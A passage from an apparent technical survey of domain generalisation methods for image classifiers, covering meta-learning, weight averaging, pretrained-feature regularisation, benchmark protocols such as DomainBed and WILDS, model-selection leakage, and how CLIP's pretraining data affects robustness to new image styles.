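1. Divide the training domains at random into a "meta-train" group with loss F and a "meta-test" group with loss G.
2. Calculate a trial update of the network's weights θ using only the meta-train group: θ′ = θ − α∇F(θ).
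3. Update the original weights to reduce F(θ) + βG(θ′).

*Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) explains that G(θ′) is approximately G(θ) − α∇F(θ)·∇G(θ) for a small α. MLDG therefore favours weights at which an update that helps one group of domains also helps the other.

MLDG, a meta-learning method, assumes that the training domains differ from each other in the same ways as they differ from the test domain. It fails if a shortcut works in all the training domains, because the gradients from every domain then push the model towards using it. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) reports that meta-learning performs well when there are very many training domains, whereas with three there are only three ways to hold one out.

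Another option is to create new training images. Mixup blends two examples and their labels:

x̃ = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ and ỹ = a·y₁ + (1 − a)·y₂,

with a random a between 0 and 1. The two images can come from different domains. Mixup assumes that labels should change gradually between examples. It does not remove a shortcut, because a blend of a red and a green digit has a matching blend of their labels.

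Augmentation changes an image and keeps its label. Recolouring the digits at random would solve Colored MNIST, but we can choose that change only because we know that colour is the problem. The same change would remove information that a classifier needs to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### Weight averaging and pretrained features

*SWAD* (2021), one of two later methods that do not compare domains, averages a network's weights over many training steps. The averaging starts when the loss on held-out data from the training domains stops improving, and ends when that loss begins to rise. The average tends to lie in a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. If a new domain changes the loss only slightly, the model should still do well there. This argument gives no reason why SWAD would learn stable features rather than shortcuts, so SWAD should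 not be expected to solve Colored MNIST. However, it is easy to combine with other methods.

MIRO starts from the idea that a few training domains cannot reveal which features will be useful in every other domain, but that a large pretrained network may already have such features. Cha, Lee and colleagues, in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, keep a frozen copy of the pretrained network and add this penalty for each feature k:

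log σₖ² + (z⁰ₖ − zₖ)²/σₖ².

Here z⁰ₖ is the feature's value in the frozen network and zₖ is its value in the network being fine-tuned. The method also learns σₖ, which determines how freely the feature can change. The logarithm stops σₖ from growing without limit. At each step, the network and its frozen copy process the same batch of images, and training reduces the classification loss plus λ times the penalty.

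Cha and colleagues tested MIRO on five standard datasets: PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wildlife photos from four locations) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). They used each domain in turn as the test domain. With ResNet-50, a medium-sized network pretrained on ImageNet, MIRO raised average accuracy from 64.2% under ordinary fine-tuning to 65.9%. With CLIP, a stronger pretrained model, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 73.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning had damaged CLIP so much that it was less accurate than ResNet-50, and MIRO prevented most of that damage. The CLIP result is weaker evidence about truly unseen domains, because its pretraining data may have included similar images. MIRO could also hurt performance where the pretrained features suit the task badly.

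### New methods in 2025 and 2026

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that requiring features to be invariant across all domains discards features that are useful in only some of them. Colour, for example, may help to recognise an animal in photos and paintings but not in sketches. Their method, MESSI, has six small networks called experts and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for each image. MESSI aligns an expert's features for a class only between domains where the router often uses that expert for that class. Further penalties encourage the router to make confident choices and use all the experts, and encourage the experts to learn different features.

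On PACS, plain ERM had 86.2% accuracy, and the expert architecture without any alignment had 89.1%. Aligning all the domains lowered this to 87.1%. Selective alignment without the routing penalties gave 89.0%, about the same as with no alignment, and the full method gave 90.9%. Training took about 12 times as long as ERM with a ResNet-50.

In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) address the problem of differing label frequencies. Their method, RC-ALIGN, holds out one training domain at each step, as MLDG can. It makes a trial update on the other domains, which pulls each image's features towards the average for the same class in different domains. On VLCS, ERM had 77.5% accuracy and MLDG 77.2%. Adding the class-by-class alignment to ERM gave most of the gain, raising accuracy to 79.6%, and adding meta-learning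 and mixup as well raised it to 81.0%.

*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The one-step generalisation ratio is the expected fall in loss on new data after one update, divided by the fall on the training data. The paper's optimiser, GENIE, scales the update of each weight so that all weights contribute about equally to this ratio, which prevents a few weights with large, noisy gradients from dominating. It also adds noise and skips some updates at random. The theory of the ratio concerns new data from the same distribution, so its link with domain generalisation is a conjecture. GENIE needs no domain labels and works with a single training domain. In that setting it averaged 58.5% on four datasets, against 51.2% for the popular optimiser Adam.

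The table compares average accuracy in unseen domains with the ERM figure from the same source. DeiT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, a more recent type of network than ResNet-50.

| Method | Source of the figures | Pretrained network | Datasets | ERM | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | Yeom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Four (no DomainNet) | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| RC-ALIGN | Yeom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Four (no DomainNet) | 68.9% | 73.0% |
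| GENIE | Cho and colleagues | ResNet-50 | All five | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| MESSI | Nguyen and colleagues | DeiT-S/16 | Four (no VLCS) | 61.9% | 66.2% |

The size of these gains, around four percentage points each, depends on the baseline. Cha and colleagues reported 64.2% for ERM with a ResNet-50 on the same five datasets, which would reduce GENIE's gain from 3.6 points to 2.7. RC-ALIGN is only one point ahead of SWAD, which is five years older.

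### Choosing a method

ERM with the best available pretrained network is a sensible starting point, since specialised methods have often failed to beat it in controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues argue that ERM needs stronger regularisation for new domains than for familiar ones. SWAD adds little computation, and MIRO is worth trying when the pretrained network is much stronger than the fine-tuning data.

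CORAL, IRM, V-REx and MLDG compare training domains, so they need at least two. With only one, augmentation is the best option if the developer knows how the test domain will differ, and GENIE is a possible alternative to a standard optimiser.

With a handful of domains, the choice of method depends on the suspected shift. If the images look different across domains but each class is about as common in one domain as in another, CORAL is the simplest alignment method to try. If label frequencies differ, the developer should balance them first or align each class separately. Balancing alone removed the shortcut in the pneumonia experiment.

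Group DRO is a good choice if the problem is a known shortcut that some training examples contradict. If no examples contradict the shortcut but its strength varies between domains, V-REx or IRM may help. IRM is preferable when some domains are noisier than others. If the shortcut is equally strong in every domain, none of these methods can detect it, and the developer needs different data or a targeted augmentation.

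With dozens of domains, MLDG becomes a better option and IRM is more likely to meet its theoretical conditions, but global alignment may work less well. In an experiment on rotated and coloured digits, Nguyen and colleagues divided a fixed amount of training data among more and more domains. CORAL's accuracy rose at first, then fell from 72.0% to 69.4%.

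## Holding out domains and choosing a model

Most of the accuracy figures for training methods come from leave-one-domain-out testing. With PACS, for example, the collection of 9,991 photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, a researcher holds out the sketches, trains a model on the other three styles and measures its accuracy on the sketches. The researcher then repeats this with a new model for each of the other styles. The score for the dataset is the average of the four accuracies.

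With ERM and a ResNet-50, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 88.1% accuracy on paintings, 77.9% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches, an average of 85.7%. This average describes the training method, since each result comes from a different model. A developer would normally deploy none of these four models, because a final model can learn from all four styles. The four results are also not independent, since any two of the models share two of their three training domains.

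### The DomainBed datasets

PACS is one of seven datasets in DomainBed, the testing software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their study. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy they reported for ERM in unseen domains.

| Dataset | Domains | What varies between domains | Classes | Images | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 | How often colour matches the label | 2 | 70,000 | 52.0% |
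| Rotated MNIST | 6 | Angle of the digits, from 0° to 75° | 10 | 70,000 | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 4 | Photo collection | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4% |
| PACS | 4 | Style | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7% |
| OfficeHome | 4 | Style (art, clip art, product pictures, photos) | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 4 | Location of a wildlife camera | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | 6 | Style, from photos to quick doodles | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2% |

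TerraIncognita comes closest to a real deployment problem, because anyone who sets up a new wildlife camera faces that problem. The style datasets are more artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label some.

### Three ways to choose a model

Every training method has hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. For IRM, DomainBed tries penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100,000. Each training run also produces many checkpoints, from which the developer must choose one. In ordinary machine learning, the developer picks the model that does best on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. Domain generalisation rules this out. If sketches are the test domain in PACS, for example, the developer is not supposed to have any sketches for validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore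 compared three alternatives.

In training-domain validation, the researcher sets aside 20% of the paintings, cartoons and photos and picks the model with the highest accuracy on that 20%. This works if models that do better on familiar styles also do better on sketches.

In leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, the researcher also holds out each training domain in turn. For each choice of hyperparameters, they train one model without the paintings, one without the cartoons and one without the photos, and test each on the style left out of its training. They keep the hyperparameters with the best average result and retrain on all three styles. The method assumes that all the styles, including sketches, come from one distribution over domains. It requires training three extra models for each choice of hyperparameters, each on only two styles.

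In oracle selection, the researcher picks the model that does best on some labelled sketches. This needs no assumption about how sketches relate to the other styles, but it breaks the rules of domain generalisation by using data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it to see how much room there was for improvement. They allowed only one evaluation on the test domain for each choice of hyperparameters, at the end of training.

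Averaged over the seven datasets, ERM had 67.0% accuracy with training-domain validation, 63.8% with cross-validation and 68.9% with oracle selection. Most of the shortfall for cross-validation comes from Colored MNIST, without which the averages are 69.5% for training-domain validation and 68.7% for cross-validation. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so each cross-validation model trains on only one and cannot learn that colour is unreliable. If the link between colour and label reverses in the validation domain, a model that relies on colour scores 10% or 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Cross-validation therefore probably selected models that were close to guessing.

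### How oracle selection inflates a comparison

Colored MNIST also shows how much oracle selection can distort a comparison between methods. When the test domain had reversed colours, IRM had 65.2% accuracy with oracle selection and ERM had 30.0%. IRM's advantage almost disappeared with training-domain validation, where IRM had 10.1% and ERM 10.0%.

In the validation images, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape only 75% of the time. Even if some value of IRM's penalty produces a model that ignores colour, the researcher discards it because a model that uses colour has higher validation accuracy. A training method that avoids a shortcut therefore needs a selection method that does not reward it. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) point out that experiments on Colored MNIST have relied on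 the test domain for model selection, which is unrealistic.

The effect is smaller on photographs but still large enough to mislead. Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy from 85.7% to 87.1% on PACS, and from 47.2% to 52.7% on TerraIncognita. Comparing ERM tuned on the test domain with ordinary ERM would therefore show an improvement of 5.5 percentage points on TerraIncognita, even though the algorithm is the same.

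Yu (2024) warns in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test domain can leak even under DomainBed's rules, because researchers still choose the range of hyperparameters to search. Yu recommends testing each trained model on several unseen domains instead of one.

Another precaution is to develop a method on one dataset and test it on others. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) studies rules for picking among the 51 checkpoints of each training run. It develops its rule on PACS, then fixes the rule's main settings for 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The paper discloses that one part of the rule was not fixed in advance and describes the comparisons that depend on it as exploratory.

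### What DomainBed found

In the 2020 study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods, including ERM, on all seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters. They then repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

The table shows ERM and its closest rivals with training-domain validation. The ± figures are standard errors over the three repetitions. The last column comes from the version published in 2021, for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran everything with 14 methods and 58,000 networks.

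| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | All seven (2020) | All seven (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| MLDG | 84.8 ± 0.6 | 68.2 ± 0.1 | 46.1 ± 0.8 | 41.8 ± 0.4 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
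| MMD | 85.0 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 0.1 | 49.3 ± 1.4 | 39.4 ± 0.8 | 66.8 | 63.3 |

CORAL had the highest average in 2020, but its lead over ERM was 0.2 points. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the standard error of that difference is also about 0.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. In 2021 the lead grew to 0.9 points, but no method improved significantly on ERM in a t-test. MMD's average fell by 3.5 points between the two versions, mostly because its accuracy on DomainNet dropped to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points.

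Some published gains disappeared when ERM and competing methods were tested under the same conditions. Representation Self-Challenging had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, but it scored 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM's 85.5% in the same version of DomainBed. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM.

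These results do not prove that specialised methods are useless. Many become ERM when their penalty is zero, so a hyperparameter search can produce a tie even if the method itself does nothing. The average also hides some differences, because nearly every method scored about 52% on Colored MNIST and 98% on Rotated MNIST under training-domain validation. On the other five datasets, CORAL led by 1.3 points in 2021, although ERM's average on them differed by 0.5 points between the two versions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM or CORAL, which seems reasonable.

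### What later tests changed

Later studies mostly confirmed that ERM is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ERM, outperformed all the recent specialised methods in the comparison on DomainBed. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which uses phone sensor data, no alternative training objective was significantly better than ERM overall. ERM++ came closest in one of the two test settings, but its gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant.

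Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods, including ERM, on chest X-rays from four sites and on intensive-care records from four regions. None of the others consistently beat ERM on the X-rays. When the researchers added artificial shortcuts to the intensive-care data, some methods did slightly better than ERM, but only if the shortcut was strong.

### WILDS and its fixed splits

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications, including wildlife monitoring, tumour detection, satellite mapping, product reviews and code completion. Many have far more domains than PACS. The wildlife dataset, for example, has 323 cameras, and the review dataset has 2,586 users.

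In WILDS, Koh and colleagues fixed the training and test data for each dataset in advance instead of rotating the test domain. In Camelyon17, for example, models decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Three hospitals provide the training data, a fourth provides validation data and a fifth is the test domain. A fixed split like this resembles deployment more closely than leave-one-domain-out testing does, and it requires fewer training runs. Researchers can also choose a model by its accuracy at the validation hospital, whose data it wasn't trained on, without using the test data. But the result depends heavily on which hospital is the test domain.

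WILDS typically scores models by their average performance when the test domains are new. When the test domains also appear in the training data but in different proportions, it typically uses performance in the worst domain. Some datasets combine the two cases. One tests models on satellite images from later years than the training images and compares their accuracy between world regions.

Koh and colleagues found that ERM did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution on every WILDS dataset, and that existing methods did not close the gap. The drop appears on every dataset partly because they accepted only shifts that cause a large drop. They left out several realistic shifts that did not, such as new locations for recognising objects from a car and new users for judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews. WILDS is therefore useful for testing remedies, but it does not show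 how often new domains cause problems.

Zhang and colleagues report that neither IRM nor CORAL improved on ERM on any of the seven datasets in an early version of WILDS, and that both were more than 10 points worse on Camelyon17. The size of that gap calls for some caution because results on Camelyon17 are unstable. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) found essentially no correlation on this dataset between a model's accuracy at the validation hospital and at the test hospital.

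One of their models, a network trained from scratch with ERM, had an error rate of 16.4% at the validation hospital and 28.7% at the test hospital. Another, a classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, had error rates of 9.7% and 7.0%. A single validation domain can therefore be a poor guide to test error, even if it is a real hospital that supplied no training data.

### Average, worst domain and gap

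The choice of score can reverse the ranking of methods. The table gives the accuracy of three methods at each location in TerraIncognita, from the 2020 version of DomainBed. The gap is the difference between a method's accuracy at its best and worst locations.

| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 60.6 | 41.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 48.9 | 35.2 | 25.4 |
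| ERM | 50.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 37.6 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 20.3 |
| Group DRO | 47.2 | 40.1 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 40.1 | 17.5 |

Mixup has the best average accuracy and group DRO the worst. Ranking the methods by worst-location accuracy or by gap reverses the order. Mixup's high average comes from one location, L100, where it beats ERM by almost 10 points. The standard errors of the worst-location accuracies are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so this example does not establish that group DRO is safer.

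None of these scores is enough alone. A model that guesses at random has almost no gap. Worst-domain accuracy can favour a shortcut, just as group DRO does on Colored MNIST. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Hwang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which colour matches the label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time in the available domains. The worst-domain accuracy is then 80% for a model that uses colour and 75% for one that uses shape.

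Hwang and colleagues propose adding the two kinds of information together. With N available domains, their score is

worst error + (worst error − best error)/(N − 2),

and lower is better. In the colour example, N is 3. The model that uses colour scores 20 + 10 = 30, and the model that uses shape scores 25 + 0 = 25, so the score correctly prefers shape.

To test this score, they built 12 versions of Colored MNIST with 101 possible domains each, so they could measure the true worst-case error of 14 training methods. The rank correlation with that error was between 0.42 and 0.91 for the new score, and between −0.46 and 0.72 for the average. The new score did better in all 12 versions. However, the comparison favours a score built on the worst domain, because the target was itself a worst-case error. Someone who cares about average performance would have little reason to switch. The score also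 depends on just two domains, so an unlucky result in either can change it a lot.

Other researchers acknowledge that averages alone can mislead but keep using them to compare their results with older ones, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does on DomainBed. If an application has a minimum acceptable accuracy, the share of domains that reach it is a useful alternative. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* analyses a goal of this kind, and notes that fewer domains meet a stricter threshold. Reporting the accuracy in every domain is best, because readers can then calculate whichever score they need.

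### Finding out why a model failed

A low score does not reveal what went wrong. Galstyan and colleagues break the test error into four parts by separating a network's features from its final classification layer. Suppose a model has a 28% error rate in a new hospital. They would measure three other error rates:

1. The model's error rate in the training hospitals, say 5%.
2. The error rate in the new hospital of the best final layer for that hospital, keeping the features fixed, say 12%.
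3. The error rate in the new hospital of a final layer fitted to the training hospitals and the new one together, say 15%.

The first 5 points of the 28% then come from failing to fit the training data. Another 7 arise because the features do not separate the classes as well in the new hospital, and 3 because no single final layer suits all the hospitals. The remaining 13 arise because training did not find a good shared final layer, even though one exists. Better features would not necessarily reduce those 13 points.

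Galstyan and colleagues found different failures in different datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour and the colours change between domains. The features still separated the digits in unseen domains, but the final layer usually failed, with error rates above 80%. Most methods made the features similar across the training domains but not in new ones. In Camelyon17, the features caused the largest part of the better models' error. As training made the hospitals harder to tell apart, the features sometimes became less useful for detecting tumours in a new hospital.

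This led the researchers to try the frozen pretrained network, which reduced ERM's test error from 28.7% to 7.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and had been trained on ImageNet. The analysis also needs labels from the new domain, so a developer should apply it to a validation domain and keep the test domain untouched.

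### Does the same problem occur with multimodal data?

Some models combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced MMDG-Bench to test whether specialised methods for such data beat ERM under equal conditions. They compared ERM with eight of these methods on six datasets and trained 7,402 networks. All the methods used the same data splits, the same number of tuning trials and training-domain validation.

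The table shows average accuracy in unseen domains after training on several domains. Results for the action datasets use video and sound. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on data from the test domain, which roughly indicates what is achievable.

| Task and domains | ERM | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 59.4% (RNA-Net) | 71.1% |
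| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 67.9% (NEL) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under four operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 69.1% (MBCD) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers in different video collections | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 60.0% (NEL) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but their figures are somewhat more favourable. MOOSA, which also learns to predict one kind of input from another, had a higher average than ERM in all ten multi-source comparisons and led by 8.3 points on motor faults. The main results are averages over three runs without error bars, so the smaller gains are hard to judge.

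The rankings were again unstable. MBCD was the best method on the kitchen data and the worst on motor faults, so a developer who chose it for motor faults because of its kitchen results would have done slightly worse than with ERM. Blurring the video of humans, animals and cartoon characters also changed the rankings. Every method lost between 8 and 13 points, and SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh. Removing the video and leaving only the sound lowered scores by 37 to 44 points.

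The type of pretraining made a larger difference than any of the specialised methods. Without any training on the task, the largest CLIP model that Dong and colleagues tested had 91.1% accuracy on humans, animals and cartoon characters, 20 percentage points more than MOOSA. Its pretraining data may well have included similar pictures. In the kitchens, its accuracy was only 33.0%, far below ERM's.

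### Signs that a reported gain is unreliable

- The paper does not explain how the researchers chose hyperparameters and checkpoints, or they used the test domain to do it.
- The ERM baseline comes from an older paper, or had a smaller network or fewer tuning trials than the new method.
- The new method and the baseline started from different pretrained networks.
- The gain is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, or the repeats did not include a new search for hyperparameters.
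- Most of the average gain comes from one dataset or one domain.
- The paper reports only averages, so readers cannot check whether the worst domain got worse.
- The researchers tested the method only on the datasets they used to develop it.

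## Checking whether pretraining has already covered the test domain

Leave-one-domain-out testing keeps the test domain out of fine-tuning, but not out of pretraining. When a researcher holds out the photos in PACS, for example, the model usually starts from a network that has already learned from more than a million ImageNet photos. A model that starts from CLIP has learned from hundreds of millions of web images, which probably include many sketches and cartoons. The score still measures accuracy on the held-out images, but it may be weak evidence that the model learned to handle a new domain from the training domains.

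Pretraining contamination comes in two forms. The pretraining data may contain copies of the test images, or different images in the same style. Removing near-copies of the test images from CLIP's pretraining data lowers its accuracy on sketches by about five percentage points, while removing all drawings and similar images more than halves that accuracy.

### Leakage from ImageNet weights

Yu looked for leakage by adapting an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to the training domains in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, while linear probing updates only the final layer and so relies more on the pretrained features. The table shows the PACS results and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is larger when two image collections have less similar features.

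| Test domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | FID from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 97.7% | 97.4% | 104 |
| Paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% | 128 |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% | 149 |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% | 210 |

Fine-tuning the whole network adds 31 points on sketches but nothing on photos, so the high accuracy on photos comes mostly from ImageNet pretraining. On OfficeHome, linear probing beat fine-tuning, with an average accuracy of 67.9% against 65.5%.

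Yu treats this pattern as evidence of leakage, but also mentions that fine-tuning could cause it by distorting pretrained features that were already good. Either way, a training method could rank higher by better preserving the features learned from ImageNet, without learning anything more from the training domains.

Yu therefore recommends comparing methods on networks trained from scratch or with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without class labels. With self-supervised weights from a method called MoCo-v2, fine-tuning beat linear probing on OfficeHome by 57.3% to 43.4%. This is consistent with leakage from ImageNet's labels, but it would also happen if MoCo-v2's features were worse. Self-supervised pretraining on photos also still exposes the network to photos, so a test domain of photos would not be new to it.

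Yu also recommended using several test domains. Using three instead of one reduced the benefit of oracle selection by 35% to 79%.

Under the new protocol, the ranking of ten methods changed considerably. With MoCo-v2 weights, Representation Self-Challenging rose from seventh to second, while Fishr, a method that looks for invariance across domains, fell from third to eighth, below ERM. SWAD stayed first. The rank correlation with results from training from scratch was 0.58 for MoCo-v2 weights and 0.26 for the usual ImageNet weights. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten methods, but they suggest that results with the usual weights are a poor guide to what a method does by itself.

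### Why CLIP coped so well with new kinds of images

When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, classifiers trained on ImageNet were much less accurate on natural shifts, such as newly collected photos or drawings of the same objects, than on ImageNet itself. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank this gap by up to 75%. Years of work on training methods had achieved nothing similar, so researchers wanted to know what caused the improvement.

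In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and CLIP's contrastive loss, which rewards the network for matching each image to its own caption. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one network on the photos with this text and another on the same photos with their class labels. The captions did not make the network more robust. Only the variety of the training images made a large difference.

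Part of CLIP's advantage may also come from how researchers measured it. They usually calculate effective robustness using a prediction from ImageNet accuracy, but ImageNet is not in-distribution for a model trained on something else. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 when the prediction used ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it used accuracy on YFCC images. The apparent gains of CLIP-like models shrank when the prediction used both accuracies. This correction makes CLIP's accuracy less surprising, but CLIP is still just as accurate on drawings.

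### Removing near-copies of the test images

Varied training data could help because a model that sees many kinds of images learns more general features, or because the data is more likely to include the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined the second possibility using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found that 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

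They then made LAION as unlike the test drawings as ImageNet is:

1. They removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training photos.
2. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet photo, measuring similarity with the features of a CLIP model.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that photo was.
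4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

Removing near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data took out 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would be expected to reach about 14%. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, the procedure left many drawings in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed very similar sketches of dogs but could keep sketches of cats.

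### Removing a whole style

Some of the same researchers later removed the style itself from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted images into three categories: natural images, which keep fine texture; renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, which have flat or simplified texture; and ambiguous images, which included collages, images of text and other unclear cases.

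They labelled 19,000 random images from the deduplicated LAION collection by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers to recognise the categories. They set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the images selected from a validation set belonged to the chosen category. These strict thresholds excluded most of the collection but left two fairly clean datasets: LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also used the classifiers to find that at least 6.4% of the images in a pruned training set from the 2023 study were renditions.

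The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several "rendition" test sets contained photos and photo test sets contained renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
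| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on random LAION images. That comparison alone does not prove that the missing renditions were responsible, because the random sample also contained many ambiguous images. The middle row is better evidence, because adding only clear renditions restored the lost accuracy.

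On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on randomly sampled images. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger datasets too, which is plausible, but CLIP's original training set was seven times as large as their biggest one. They also tested only one kind of shift, from natural images to renditions.

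### Can other styles make up for a missing one?

LAION-Natural excludes every kind of rendition, whereas domain generalisation usually allows training on some styles and testing on another. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this more favourable case. They trained small CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photos, added chosen styles from DomainNet, and kept the total number of images similar.

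CLIP's accuracy on sketches was 19.5% when it was trained almost only on natural images. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%. Accuracy reached 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of the tested classes, so the other styles closed about 43% of the 24.8-point gap. CLIP can generalise to a new style to some extent, but training on the style itself works considerably better.

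The benefit of training on other styles depends on how they are related to the test style. No mixture of other styles gave good results on DomainNet's quick doodles. Kempf and colleagues found that the networks used few of the same internal features for the doodles as for other images.

The same study found that partial contamination can also lower a score. Models that saw sketches of some DomainNet classes in training recognised sketches of other DomainNet classes with 28.1% accuracy, slightly worse than models that saw no sketches. They may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes they had seen sketched. When the training sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. An auditor who finds some sketches in the pretraining data therefore cannot assume that they raised the score.

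### The alignment hypothesis

Even if the pretraining data contains images similar to the test images, a model may not have learned them well. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) found that an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify it correctly. They instead propose the alignment hypothesis, which states that accuracy after fine-tuning will be high if and only if pretraining has already linked the image closely to the name of its class.

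Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers that the model produces before fine-tuning:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here u represents the image and v represents a text that names the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". The score is higher when u and v point in more similar directions.

Teterwak and colleagues calculated this score for every image in five DomainBed datasets, using a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because they often contained the class name as text. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if below. They chose 0.21 somewhat subjectively, because accuracy started to improve at roughly that score.

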